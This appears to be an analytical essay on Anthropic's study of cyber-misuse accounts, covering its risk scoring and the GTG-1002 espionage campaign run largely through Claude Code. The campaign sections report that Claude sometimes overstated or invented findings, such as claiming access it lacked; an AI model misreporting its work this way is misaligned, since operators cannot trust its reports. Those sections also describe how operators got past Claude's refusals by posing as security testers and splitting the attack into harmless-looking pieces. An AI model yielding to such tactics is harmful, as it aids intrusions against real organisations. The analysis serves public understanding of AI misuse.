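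Claude grades skill from the user's prompts and use of tools. It considers how much expertise the work requires, how capable the user seems, whether the tools are custom-made or widely available, and how deep the capability goes. Some of these criteria describe the work more than the person. A beginner who asks Claude Code for a custom program may look like an expert because Claude did the work, while an expert who gives short, plain instructions may look like a beginner. Guru and colleagues do not report how often a human specialist would agree with Claude's grades.

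Anthropic also doesn't explain how the points are divided within each part. The interface could be worth 5 of the 35 points for vulnerability, or 25, and the difference matters for one of the study's findings.

The total places each account in one of four tiers: low, medium, high or critical. Neither the longer report nor the news post gives the cut-offs, so readers cannot tell where the high tier begins. The cut-off between low and medium must fall near the middle of the group, because 33.5% of accounts scored medium or higher in the first half of the year and 56.1% in the second. It is therefore probably close to the average score of 46.8, and similar accounts a point or two apart could land in different tiers.

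### Why the parts are added

Security specialists often estimate risk by multiplying threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of the three is zero. Guru and colleagues say this suits predicting whether an attack will succeed, since one missing factor can stop it. They instead wanted to know which accounts deserve attention, including those where a factor is missing or unclear.

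In an invented example, an account's owner clearly means harm and has used Claude Code to build a harmful program that works. The graders give the account 28 points for threat and 28 for vulnerability, but 0 for impact because they have no sign that anybody has used the program. Adding the three scores gives 56, well above the average, while multiplying them gives 0 and puts the account at the bottom of the list. Scoring 3 points for impact would barely raise the product. If each part is treated as a fraction of its maximum, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 6 out of 100, whereas the sum is 59.

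Guru and colleagues also describe a case with no clear intent, in which an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding agent accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself between computers. A score calculated by multiplication would be zero, but Anthropic would want to know about the case and add safeguards.

Under Anthropic's definitions, few accounts should score zero on a whole part. Impact includes potential consequences, so working malware ought to earn some points before anybody uses it. Threat includes skill and evasion as well as intent. But adding the parts also makes a large difference for accounts that score low but above zero on one of them, as the 3 points for impact show.

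A drawback of adding the parts is that very different accounts can get the same total. The invented account has no known victim, yet its 56 points are almost exactly the average for the accounts that used Claude for lateral movement. In principle, an account could reach 70 with no impact. Guru and colleagues say their scores measure "how concerning an AI-involved misuse case is" and do not predict whether an attack will succeed. The score would be a poor predictor of success even if Anthropic multiplied the three parts instead of adding them, because none of them covers the target's defences.

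The score also does not measure uplift, the extra capability that an attacker gets from AI, although Guru and colleagues sometimes write as if it did. Skill adds points, even though a skilled attacker may need Claude least. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm was caused with AI than without it, and judges it by speed, scale and depth. ARiES includes no estimate of what the attacker could have done without AI. The total also does not show whether a high score reflects a dangerous person, a very helpful model or serious consequences.

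### Accounts that used Claude inside a network scored higher

The 54 accounts that used Claude for lateral movement had an average risk score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the overall average. Guru and colleagues put the gap between these accounts and the rest at 10.5 points, though the gap calculated from the two published averages is about 10.3. They call lateral movement the strongest marker of a high-risk actor and say no other technique came close.

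The gap is not due to one extreme score. The group behind the November 2025 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100, but if it is one of the 54, leaving it out lowers their average only to about 55.6.

Most accounts that scored medium or higher still showed no lateral movement. At least a third of all accounts, or about 279, scored in that range. Even if all 54 accounts with lateral movement were among them, at least 225 others were not using it. An investigator who looked only for lateral movement would miss at least four-fifths of the accounts scored medium or higher.

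Guru and colleagues also list five techniques that were three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among all accounts:

- Remote services, or logging in to one computer from another.
- Valid accounts, or using a genuine account to get in or move around.
- Credential dumping, or extracting stored passwords and similar secrets from a computer.
- Archiving collected data, or packing up files before copying them out.
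- Web shells, or small programs planted on a web server that let an attacker control it from afar.

An attacker typically uses these after breaking in, so they fit the lateral-movement result. But some of the counts are very small. Fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote services, at most 1.3% of the total. Guru and colleagues do not say how many accounts they class as highest-risk. If there were 50, two accounts using remote services would make the technique three times as common in that group as overall, and three would make it four and a half times as common. One person's activity or one labelling mistake could make that difference. The figures for the other four techniques may be more reliable, but Guru and colleagues do not give the counts behind them.

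Rare techniques can also reach higher ratios in this comparison than common ones. Malware development appears in 67.3% of all accounts, so even if every high-risk account did it, it would be only about 1.5 times as common among them as among all accounts. For defense evasion, the limit is about 1.2. Guru and colleagues report that the highest- and lowest-risk accounts used defense evasion and resource development at about the same rate, which they call unsurprising for such common tactics.

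Guru and colleagues' result for targeted phishing is more informative. Fewer than half of the accounts in Verizon's earlier set can have used Claude for any kind of phishing, so there was room for a large difference between high- and low-risk accounts, but the researchers found little. They also found little difference for credential stuffing, which means trying stolen passwords on many websites. Higher scores therefore do seem to be more closely associated with using Claude inside a network than with using it to break in by ordinary methods, at least on Anthropic's scale.

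### Skill and number of techniques were weak guides

Guru and colleagues then looked at attributes that security analysts traditionally use to judge attackers. The news post reports a separate finding that is easy to confuse with their results but does not involve the risk score.

| What Anthropic compared | Result |
|---|---|
| Skill and the rest of the risk score | r = 0.28 |
| Number of techniques and the risk score | r = 0.27 |
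| Interface and risk | No statistically significant difference |
| Skill and number of techniques | About 16 techniques for the least skilled, about 20 for the most skilled |

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It is 1 if they rise together perfectly, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls steadily as the other rises. With r = 0.28, the more skilled user in a random pair of accounts has the higher score on everything else about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, assuming that both measures follow a bell curve. The percentage is almost the same for the number of techniques.

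With 832 accounts, correlations of this size are very unlikely to be due to chance, so skill and breadth help predict the score, but only weakly.

Lateral movement may correlate no more strongly with the risk score than the number of techniques does. Guru and colleagues report correlations for skill and breadth but an average gap in scores for lateral movement, so readers cannot compare them directly. Converting the gap into a correlation requires the scores' standard deviation, which is roughly how far a typical account lies from the average, and Guru and colleagues do not publish it. If it were 10 points, lateral movement would correlate with the score at about 0.26. At 15 points, the correlation would be about 0.17. It would exceed the correlation for the number of techniques only if the standard deviation were below about 9.6 points.

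Lateral movement is rare. When an account shows it, the expected score is about 10 points higher, which is useful to someone investigating that account. But it doesn't help rank the other 778 accounts, which don't show it. Guru and colleagues have not shown that lateral movement ranks accounts better than the traditional attributes they call weak, though they may be right that it is their strongest single marker.

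The correlation between skill and the rest of the score may also be too low. If only half of the variation in Claude's skill grades reflected real differences in skill, the true correlation would be about 0.40. The way accounts entered the study could also weaken it. Blunt requests earn points for clear intent, so unskilled users who make them may score higher on intent than skilled users who hide their purpose.

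The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in its briefing *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that some of the most skilled attackers may also be missing because they deliberately avoid Claude. If so, the study compares beginners more with moderately skilled users than with experts, and will understate the effect of skill.

In the news post, Anthropic describes the gap between 16 and 20 techniques as little correlation. The most skilled users had about a quarter more techniques, a modest but not negligible difference. Anthropic gives neither the size of the two groups nor a correlation coefficient. The result suggests that an analyst cannot infer much about a user's skill from the number of techniques, but it does not show whether skill or the number of techniques makes an attacker dangerous.

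### Has the relationship changed?

Anthropic concludes that the traditional signals "no longer" give an accurate picture of risk. This implies that they once did, which may be true, but the study has no data from before people used AI in attacks. Guru and colleagues suggest that using 16 techniques might have indicated a mature, well-funded operation five years ago. They give no figure for an ordinary attacker then, and the 16 techniques in their data include requests as well as actions.

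Testing whether the correlations have weakened would require comparable records of older intrusions, with skill and breadth measured in the same way. The correlations may always have been modest. Even before language models existed, a patient attacker with one good password could do more harm than one who used thirty techniques.

Mishcon de Reya nevertheless takes the weak correlations as a reason for organisations to reassess their threat models, because attackers they would once have dismissed may now be more dangerous. The advice is sensible as a precaution, but the correlations alone do not support it, since they cover a single year and are based on Anthropic's level of concern, not damage to victims.

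### Interface is part of the score

Guru and colleagues found that accounts that used only the chat interface, only the API or only agentic coding tools had "statistically indistinguishable" risk profiles. They conclude that the platform does not affect how risky an attacker's actions are.

But the score gives extra points for using the API or an agentic coding tool, because both can automate actions. These points can hide a difference between groups in the rest of the score. Suppose, for illustration, that using Claude Code instead of chat adds 8 points. If both groups have the same average score, chat users must average 8 more points on everything else. If using Claude Code adds only 1 point, the two groups are nearly equal on everything else.

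The way accounts were selected for bans could produce such a difference. A chat account contains little besides the conversation, so Anthropic may ban a chat user for cyber misuse mainly when the conversation is explicit, and such accounts would score high for intent. A Claude Code account can also show the user's files, commands and results, which give investigators other grounds for a ban.

A statistically insignificant result also does not show that two groups are the same. Four-fifths of the accounts used Claude Code, and the remaining 166 or so include everyone who used only chat, only the API, or both. One of the groups compared may therefore have been too small to reveal a moderate difference. Guru and colleagues do not publish the group sizes or the range of differences consistent with their data.

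It is also debatable whether the interface should add to the score at all. In its September report, Anthropic describes autonomy and harm as "separate axes" and says that a human directed every step in several of the most serious compromises. Watching for automation is reasonable because it can make an operation faster and larger. But if a score includes points for the ability to automate, it is not independent evidence that automated attacks are more dangerous.

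### What Anthropic's check for circularity settles

Guru and colleagues took skill out of the risk score before calculating the r of 0.28, because skill would correlate with the full score just by being part of it. In the same way, height would correlate with "height plus weight" even if tall people weighed no more than short people.

Anthropic also ranked all 832 accounts twice, once by the full score and once by the score without skill. The rank correlation between the two lists was 0.96. This measure compares positions rather than points, and it would be 1 if every account kept its place and about 0 if the two orders were unrelated. The top six accounts were in the same order on both lists.

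Outsiders cannot check the grades Claude gave for skill, but those grades are not why the top accounts ranked highest. Anthropic would have ended up with much the same list even if Claude had graded skill badly.

The 0.96 correlation is weaker evidence that skill doesn't matter than it may seem. The rankings with and without skill share every other component, so they were bound to be similar unless skill carried a lot of weight. Even if Claude had graded skill at random, the rankings would still correlate at about 0.96 if those grades varied a little over a quarter as much as the rest of the score. The check mainly shows that skill has a limited influence on the total, partly because of how Anthropic designed the score.

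The check also does not resolve the circularity in the lateral-movement finding. Guru and colleagues write that lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells "carry the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". They may mean that the formula gives extra points for these techniques, in which case accounts that used them scored higher at least partly because Anthropic decided they should. Or they may mean only that accounts that used these techniques had higher scores on average, which would restate the finding.

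Even on the second reading, the same evidence affects both the technique label and the risk score. Suppose the furniture gang uses Claude to move from the bookkeeper's computer to the machine that holds the customer records. An analyst labels this lateral movement, and the investigator who grades impact adds points because the gang is inside a real company's network. Lateral movement then goes with a high score because Anthropic's staff based both the label and the score on the same activity.

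Alarm would be justified, because someone moving around a stranger's network is clearly a more urgent problem than someone still writing malware at home. But the score adds little independent support for that judgement. Cardiet and colleagues go too far when they cite the 10-point gap to support their statement that "the rare techniques are the dangerous ones". The gap shows that Anthropic found accounts using one rare tactic more concerning on average.

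Anthropic could help explain the gap by publishing the average threat, vulnerability and impact points separately for the 54 accounts. If most of the extra 10 points came from impact, lateral movement would probably indicate that investigators had found a victim or expected serious harm. If most came from vulnerability, either Claude was unusually capable of helping with the requests or the users chose riskier interfaces. The rank check makes it unlikely that skill explains most of the gap, but it cannot separate the other explanations. Anthropic could also repeat the ranking without the interface points, and ask graders to score impact without seeing the details that led to the technique labels.

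### No outside measure of harm

None of these checks would show that accounts with high scores did more damage. To show that, Anthropic would need to compare the scores with measures of damage that weren't used to produce them, such as confirmed break-ins, the amount of data stolen or victims' losses, and Guru and colleagues report no such comparison.

Lateral movement, or moving from one machine to another inside a network, was Anthropic's strongest marker of risk, but it might not track how much a victim loses. Suppose a gang breaks into the computer of a furniture maker's bookkeeper. If the customer records are stored on that computer, the gang can steal them without moving to another machine. The company loses the same records as it would if they were stored elsewhere on the network, but the gang's account lacks the marker. Another attacker might move through ten machines and find nothing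 worth taking.

Anthropic learns the outcome of some operations. In its September report, it says that one hacktivist gained internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets. If Anthropic knows as much about even a few dozen accounts in the June study, it could test whether those with confirmed victims scored higher than the others. The test would have to use only the threat and vulnerability parts of the score, because confirmed consequences already count towards impact.

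## What changed between the two halves of the year

The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six. Guru and colleagues present this as their most striking result, and it is the main evidence for Anthropic's conclusion that AI is making attackers more dangerous.

| What Anthropic compared | First half to second half |
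|---|---|
| Accounts scoring medium risk or higher | From 33.5% to 56.1% |
| Median number of techniques per account | 16 in both halves |
| Account discovery | Up 8.9% |
| Automated exfiltration, or copying data out by program | Up 6.2% |
| Developing capabilities | Down 12% |
| Phishing | Down 8.6% |

The two halves contain different accounts, presumably sorted by when Anthropic banned them. The second group scored higher than the first, but this doesn't show that individual users became more dangerous.

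Guru and colleagues do not state how many accounts fall in each half. If there were 416 in each, the number scoring medium or higher rose from about 139 to about 233, a far larger increase than random variation would produce. Even if one half had only 100 accounts, chance would be a poor explanation. The increase could reflect a change in the attackers, in Claude, or in the kind of account that Anthropic caught and documented.

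### The rise was mostly from low to medium

At most seven of the 793 accounts in Verizon's earlier set (under 1%) were rated high or critical, and the rest were low or medium. This suggests that the second half of the year added many medium-risk accounts and few, if any, high or critical ones. If Guru and colleagues' "highest-risk" accounts are those rated high or critical, their comparison of techniques between those accounts and the rest is based on a handful of users.

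However, Verizon's figure may come from a different score. Verizon describes a rating based on signals such as the user's technical skill, the platform and the number of times Anthropic's detection systems flagged the user. Guru and colleagues also list skill and platform in their description of ARiES, but they include intent and impact instead of a count of flags. Verizon may have described the same score more briefly, since the tiers have the same names, or Anthropic may have revised the score before June.

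Guru and colleagues report that most accounts in the second half of the year scored medium. If more than 50% scored medium and 56.1% scored medium or higher, then at most about 6% scored high or critical. The top two tiers can therefore account for no more than about 6 points of the 22.6-point increase.

The average score probably rose less than the increase from 33.5% to 56.1% in the share of accounts rated medium or higher suggests. The line between low and medium is near the middle of the group, so a few extra points each would move many accounts across it. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average would have to rise about 6 points to produce the whole change with a standard deviation of 10 points, or about 9 with a standard deviation of 15. Guru and colleagues report the average for the year, 46.8, but not for each half.

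In May, Verizon named the number of higher-risk actors as something the industry should track, but it did not report the rise. Most of the rise should already have been in the data it received. If the two halves had equal numbers of accounts, the second-half share would stay above 51% without the 39 accounts Anthropic added afterwards, even if all 39 scored medium or higher.

### What "up 8.9%" means

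The changes in technique are harder to interpret because neither of Anthropic's write-ups of the study specifies whether they are relative changes or percentage points. If, for example, 20% of the accounts in the first half used Claude for account discovery, a relative increase of 8.9% would bring the share to 21.8%, while an increase of 8.9 percentage points would bring it to 28.9%. With 416 accounts in each half, the relative increase would mean about 7 more accounts and the percentage-point increase about 37 more.

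An increase of seven accounts could easily be chance, but an increase of 37 probably could not. Whether there is good evidence of a change in account discovery therefore depends on the unit.

Guru and colleagues write of an increase in "occurrences", which suggests a relative change in the number of observations. In that case, automated exfiltration rose very little. The whole exfiltration tactic has only about 390 observations across both halves, so even if all of them were automated exfiltration, a 6.2% increase would be about a dozen observations. The change also depends on how many accounts each half contains. If the second half had 9% more accounts, an 8.9% increase in account discovery would mean that users asked for it about as often as before.

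The fall in capability development is better supported, if the 12% figure refers to the share of accounts. Over the whole year, 69% of accounts used Claude for capability development. If each half had the same number of accounts, a relative fall of 12% would mean a drop from about 73% to 65%, and a fall of 12 percentage points would mean a drop from 75% to 63%. Either drop would be unlikely to happen by chance.

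Anthropic also chose which changes to report. It observed 482 techniques and sub-techniques, and with that many, some will rise or fall 9% by chance. The four it mentions are sensible choices because they come from different stages of an attack, but readers would need the full list to see whether other late-stage techniques also rose.

### The short and long versions of the findings

Anthropic says in its news post that attackers shifted from using AI to get into systems towards using it to work inside them, and gives the rise in account discovery and the fall in phishing as examples. A reader could easily conclude that attackers now use Claude mainly inside other people's networks.

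Guru and colleagues are more cautious in the longer report. They describe a "subtle directional shift" and say that the most common techniques, and how often people used them, changed little. They also say that the concentration of AI use in the early stages of an attack "remained stable" over the year.

Both versions can be true, because one emphasises the direction of change and the other the overall pattern. If the fall in capability development refers to the share of accounts, nearly two-thirds of accounts in the second half were still using Claude to make tools. A somewhat larger minority than in the first half may also have been using it for work inside a network. Cardiet and colleagues make both points in their article, writing that attackers still use AI mostly for preparation and that AI is "moving further down the kill chain".

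The unchanged median suggests that the typical user did not start asking for help with a wider range of techniques. If use of some late-stage techniques grew, it probably partly replaced other requests. A few users may also have started asking for help with a much wider range, which a median would not show.

Even the shift towards later stages of an attack is uncertain. Guru and colleagues say the techniques that became more common imply that the attacker is already inside a network, but a request for a program to use later gets the same label.

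Guru and colleagues also say that the growth in risk was concentrated among accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, credential dumping and web shells. Lateral movement alone cannot explain all of the growth. If each half of the year had the same number of accounts, about 94 more accounts scored medium or higher in the second half than in the first, but only 54 accounts used Claude for lateral movement in the entire year. Even if all 54 were in the second half and scored at least medium, about 40 of the additional accounts would remain unexplained. Credential dumping and web shells might explain the rest, but Guru and colleagues do not say how many accounts used Claude for them.

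### Why scores rose while techniques barely changed

The risk scores changed much more than the techniques did. A good explanation has to account for both.

**Attackers changed.** Anthropic emphasises this explanation. In the second half, Guru and colleagues saw more specialised attackers building tools to exploit software flaws and to control compromised computers remotely. They also saw more people with low or moderate skill using Claude in live operations. They give no counts for either group. The first group's tool-building is preparation for attacks, and much of it would normally count as capability development, a category that fell in the second half.

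The second group is more important to Anthropic's argument, and it could have grown without much effect on the technique figures, because an account gets the same label whether Claude wrote a program or ran it inside a victim's network. It would be a serious change if attackers had handed much more of the work to Claude, but Anthropic has not published the share of observations in which Claude carried out the action itself.

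**Claude became more capable.** The score includes points for how much the model can help with the requested harm. Suppose the furniture gang asks for a harmful program in April 2025 and gets code that crashes, and another gang makes the same request in January 2026 and gets code that works. The second gang should score higher, even though it is no more skilled.

Models improved quickly during the study. In November 2025, Anthropic said its evaluations showed cyber capabilities doubling in six months. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete on their own. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the institute estimated in November 2025 that this length was doubling every 8 months, then revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. At those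 rates, the length would grow 1.7 to 2.4 times in six months, the time between the midpoints of the study's two halves.

Longer tasks do not translate directly into points, and AISI tests the most advanced models, which the banned users may not have had. Still, the capability and interface points together can reach 35, so better models could plausibly account for a good part of an increase of 6 to 9 points. The increase would still be real, since a gang with working malware is more dangerous than one with code that crashes. It would support Anthropic's claim that AI is making attackers more dangerous, but not its claim that this comes from their using AI in later stages of an attack.

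**More attackers used coding agents.** Accounts that used Claude Code scored higher than those that used the chat interface, so the average would also rise if more people used Claude Code. This effect is probably too small to explain the whole increase. About 80% of accounts used Claude Code, so if both halves had the same number of accounts, the share could have risen at most from 60% to 100%. If Claude Code accounts scored 8 points higher than chat accounts, even that would add only 3.2 points to the average, and a rise from 70% to 90% would add 1.6. Coding agents may have had a larger indirect effect by making it easier to hand over whole tasks, but that would again mean attackers changed what they did with Claude.

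**Anthropic got better at detection.** Guru and colleagues acknowledge that improved detection may have contributed to the rise. Anthropic left this caveat out of its news post. After the espionage campaign of September 2025, Anthropic said it had expanded its detection and developed better classifiers. In February 2026, it was introducing "probes" that monitor Claude's internal activity as it generates a response and flag possible misuse (Fortune, 2026). The probes could have affected at most the last month or two of the study, but the new classifiers could have affected several months.

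Better detection could raise the scores in two ways. Anthropic might catch more of the careful, capable users it had previously missed. Safety classifiers also help to set the impact points, so a classifier that detects more harm could raise the score for the same behaviour. But better detection could also lower the scores, because users Anthropic bans early have less time to do anything serious. Guru and colleagues do not estimate the size or direction of the effect.

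**Anthropic documented a different mix of cases.** Anthropic's bans of all kinds more than doubled from the first half of 2025 to the second. If cyber cases also grew, investigators with limited time may have concentrated on the serious ones and written up fewer minor ones. The mix could also change if safeguards push some attackers towards models they can run themselves, as Cardiet and colleagues expect, because those who stay on Claude may differ from those who leave.

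Detection and documentation alone could explain the rise only if accounts scoring medium or higher became about two and a half times as likely to enter the study, relative to low-risk accounts. In a hypothetical case, Anthropic bans 1,000 cyber accounts in each half, and 335 of them merit a medium score or higher each time. In the first half it documents 40% of each group, so 33.5% of its sample scores medium or higher. In the second half it documents all 335 of the higher-risk accounts but still only 40% of the low-risk ones. The share in the sample rises to about 56%, even though the attackers have not changed.

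That is a large change in procedure, and there is no direct evidence that it happened. But smaller changes of this kind are quite plausible and would explain part of the rise. It is less likely that investigators were just writing longer summaries, because they would then probably have recorded more techniques per account, and the median stayed at 16.

The rise in scores most likely has several causes. The published changes in technique are too small to explain much of it, and the extra points for coding agents probably are too. Better models, better detection and a shift from requesting code to having Claude run it are all consistent with higher scores and stable techniques. The published figures do not show how much each contributed.

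### Is the number of attackers growing?

The half-year figures do not support Guru and colleagues' claim that the number of people using AI for cyber operations is growing, because the share of accounts scoring medium or higher can rise while the number of accounts falls. If 500 of the 832 accounts were from the first half and 332 from the second, the number of accounts would have fallen by a third, while the number scoring medium or higher would have risen from about 168 to 186.

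The number of medium- or higher-risk accounts in the sample probably rose. It would not have risen if the second half contained fewer than about 312 of the 832 accounts, but that would be a very uneven split. This conclusion applies only to accounts that Anthropic documented.

Anthropic's overall ban figures do not settle the question either, because they cover every kind of violation. Even a count of cyber bans would be ambiguous. If Claude's users and cyber bans both doubled, there would probably be more attackers, but they would be no more common among users than before. If Anthropic also introduced a better classifier that year, some of the additional bans would be of people it would previously have missed.

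More attackers very probably used AI in early 2026 than in early 2025, because more people in general did. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes further operations, but they are selected cases, so the missing count of attackers who used AI can't be worked out from them.

### Figures that would separate the explanations

Anthropic could narrow down the explanations, without identifying anyone, by publishing monthly figures instead of two half-year averages. The averages cannot show whether the scores rose steadily or jumped in a single month.

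| Monthly figure | What a rise would suggest |
|---|---|
| Share of observations in which Claude carried out the action itself | Attackers were handing over more of the work |
| Average capability points for similar requests | Claude had become more helpful to attackers |
| Share of accounts that used Claude Code | Coding agents had spread |
| Share of accounts that only a new classifier had flagged | Better detection had changed the sample |
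| Share of banned low-risk cyber accounts left out for lack of detail | Anthropic was documenting fewer minor cases |

A jump in the month after Anthropic released a new model would also suggest that the model was responsible, while a jump just after it introduced a new classifier would suggest better detection. Anthropic could also recalculate the second-half share using only accounts that its early 2025 detection systems would have caught. If the share stayed near 56%, better detection would be a weak explanation for the increase. If it fell most of the way back to 33.5%, the increase, which is the study's most striking result, would mainly reflect better monitoring by Anthropic.

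## The espionage campaign that an AI agent largely carried out

A group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 received the highest score in the June study, 100 out of 100, although it used about as many tactics and techniques as attackers rated medium risk. Anthropic uses this contrast to argue that the software an attacker builds around a model is becoming a better sign of danger than the attacker's techniques.

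### The campaign

Anthropic detected the group in mid-September 2025 and published its account in November. It said with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group had tried to break into about 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies.

Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) puts the number at up to four, or about 13% of the targets. The victims included technology companies and government agencies, though not the US government, and in some cases the group stole sensitive information. Some coverage confused attempts with successes. For example, CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* opens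 by reporting at least 30 breached organisations.

The group's operators first built a framework, the software that ran the campaign. When an operator entered a target, the framework gave copies of Claude Code a series of small tasks, often against several organisations at once. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this kind of work, so the operators claimed to work for security companies and to be testing clients' defences. They also divided the attack into pieces that looked harmless on their own. Logan Graham, the head of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, testified at a congressional hearing in December 2025 that the group spread the pieces over many accounts and hid where its traffic came from (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026).

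| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the targets' systems and looked for weaknesses | Reviewed the findings |
| Breaking in | Prepared and tested a way in, then used it | Approved the step from looking to breaking in |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other secrets, and found out which systems they opened | Authorised their use, and access to especially sensitive systems |
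| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | Decided what to take |
| Keeping records | Wrote up each stage as it went along | Used the notes to resume work or hand it over |

Anthropic also saw signs that the operators passed their access to other teams, which could then stay in the victims' networks for longer.

An automated system at Anthropic flagged the activity within two weeks of the first confirmed attack, and investigators spent the next ten days banning accounts and notifying the affected organisations. At the hearing, Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken that long. Graham said the attackers had hidden their traffic, split their work into harmless-looking pieces and falsely claimed to be doing security testing.

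### How much of the work the AI did

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the "tactical work" on its own and that people did the rest. In its shorter post on the campaign, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions per hacking campaign.

It is unclear what the percentages measure, but they do not seem to be shares of time. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and using a way into a target, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the break-in. In the other, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting the contents of a database, and a person spent five to twenty minutes on review. Based on these figures, the person accounted for at most about 14% of the combined time, and possibly as little as about 1%.

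The percentages most likely leave out the work of building the framework. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team and co-wrote the June study, told CyberScoop that people did this work and that it was the hardest part of the operation.

Anthropic bases its view of Claude's independence partly on speed. At the busiest point, Claude received thousands of requests, often several per second, far more than a person could type. (Anthropic first wrote "thousands of requests per second" in its post and corrected this the next day.) Claude also took in much more data than it produced as text, which suggests that it was analysing stolen material rather than writing explanations for a person to read.

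The speed shows that a program was sending the requests, but not how much Claude decided for itself, since an ordinary script can also send several requests per second. According to Anthropic, the framework kept track of the attack, moved it from one phase to the next and combined the results. So software that people had designed beforehand did some of what Anthropic calls AI orchestration. Claude's independence was clearest within a phase, where it chose what to examine next based on what it had just found.

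Graham gave the committee a preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude could do the work of a ten-person team. This matches the upper end of Anthropic's range, where the operator does 10% of the work. If the operator does 20%, the two together do the work of five people.

Claude also frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported getting into an internal system when it had not. The operators had to spend time checking its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

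Anthropic did not publish an error rate. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, suggests that such mistakes may explain why the group broke into so few of its targets. They may have contributed, but it is hard to tell whether breaching up to four of 30 targets is a poor result without a success rate for similar attacks by people alone.

### What security researchers doubted

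Anthropic's report drew criticism within days, much of it because outsiders could not check the account. Reports on break-ins usually include indicators of compromise, which are traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers, that other organisations can look for in their own records. Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the report therefore gave defenders nothing to act on. Murray, a computer security academic at the University of Melbourne, pointed out that organisations could not use it to find out whether the same group had attacked them.

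The Stack quotes a security specialist known as djnn, who objected that little of the information was verifiable. It also cites an October 2025 report in which the security firm Volexity described another group of suspected Chinese hackers using AI and did include indicators.

Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations that had information-sharing agreements with it. Graham later testified that the recipients included other leading AI developers. This answers only part of the complaint, because companies without such an agreement could not use the indicators to search for the group, and independent researchers still had no way to test Anthropic's account.

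Others doubted how autonomous the attack had been. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, Katerina Mitrokotsa, a cybersecurity professor at the University of St. Gallen, called it "a hybrid model" with people supervising the critical decisions. She found the 90% figure hard to believe and thought existing automation could be similarly efficient. Seun Ajao of Manchester Metropolitan University found many of the details plausible but thought Anthropic had probably overstated parts of the story.

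Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attack. But she noted that outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had sped up, how often people had to step in or how reliable the results were. Anthropic's count of four to six critical decisions only partly shows how often people had to step in, because it leaves out the routine checking that Claude's mistakes made necessary.

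Klein told CyberScoop that the operation was "not fully automatic or fully agentic" and that Claude waited for a person to review its reconnaissance before going further. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025) describes the operation as "AI-assisted, partially autonomous". That is a better description than "without substantial human intervention", the phrase in Anthropic's post, because people controlled every major step towards the victims' data.

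Commentators disagreed less about whether the campaign was novel. Beaumont said that the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Graham agreed in his testimony that the campaign had produced no fundamentally new ones. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, told Live Science that the attacks themselves were "trivial" and that the alarming part was how much of the orchestration the AI had handled. Michael Coates, a cybersecurity investor, made a similar point at the hearing. These views are compatible, since Beaumont was asking what defenders should look for, while Wilkes and Coates were more concerned with how much one attacker could now do.

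Some critics questioned Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, accused the company of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models out of existence. Meta had released open-weight models and also had an interest in that debate. A questionable motive would not make Anthropic's facts wrong, but it is a good reason to want evidence that outsiders can check.

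### Who was behind it

Anthropic has published only part of its evidence that the group worked for the Chinese state. Graham cited the network the group used to hide its traffic, and targets that matched those of earlier Chinese operations. He also said the operators kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks, and took Chinese national holidays off. Klein said the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state-sponsored groups, and that there was further evidence he could not reveal.

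The working hours are weak evidence, because other places share China's time zone and a careful group could imitate Chinese office hours. The overlaps could be much stronger evidence, but outsiders cannot assess them without the details. The Chinese embassy in Washington responded that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using cybersecurity to smear China. In its September 2026 report on misuse, Anthropic calls the campaign "suspected state-sponsored". This is more cautious than its wording in November 2025, but Anthropic does not say that it has changed its assessment.

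Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found the choice of Claude odd because a Chinese state group could have used a private model instead of one whose American owner was likely to detect it. She suggested that the hackers wanted publicity, to show Washington what they could do. Graham said they used Claude because American models were the most advanced, which he credited to US restrictions on China's access to powerful chips. He also used the case to argue for keeping those restrictions. Graham's explanation requires fewer assumptions, and the group's efforts to hide its traffic make it less likely that it wanted attention. Still, neither he nor Saade had direct evidence of the group's reasons.

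Later official accounts of the campaign rely on Anthropic's own investigation. MITRE now lists the campaign in ATT&CK, but its entry, *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, cites Anthropic's November report for what the group did. Graham's sworn testimony added useful details, but he was also describing Anthropic's findings. Stronger confirmation would have to come from someone with separate evidence, such as a victim or an investigator who had examined a victim's network.

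### Why the June study returns to the case

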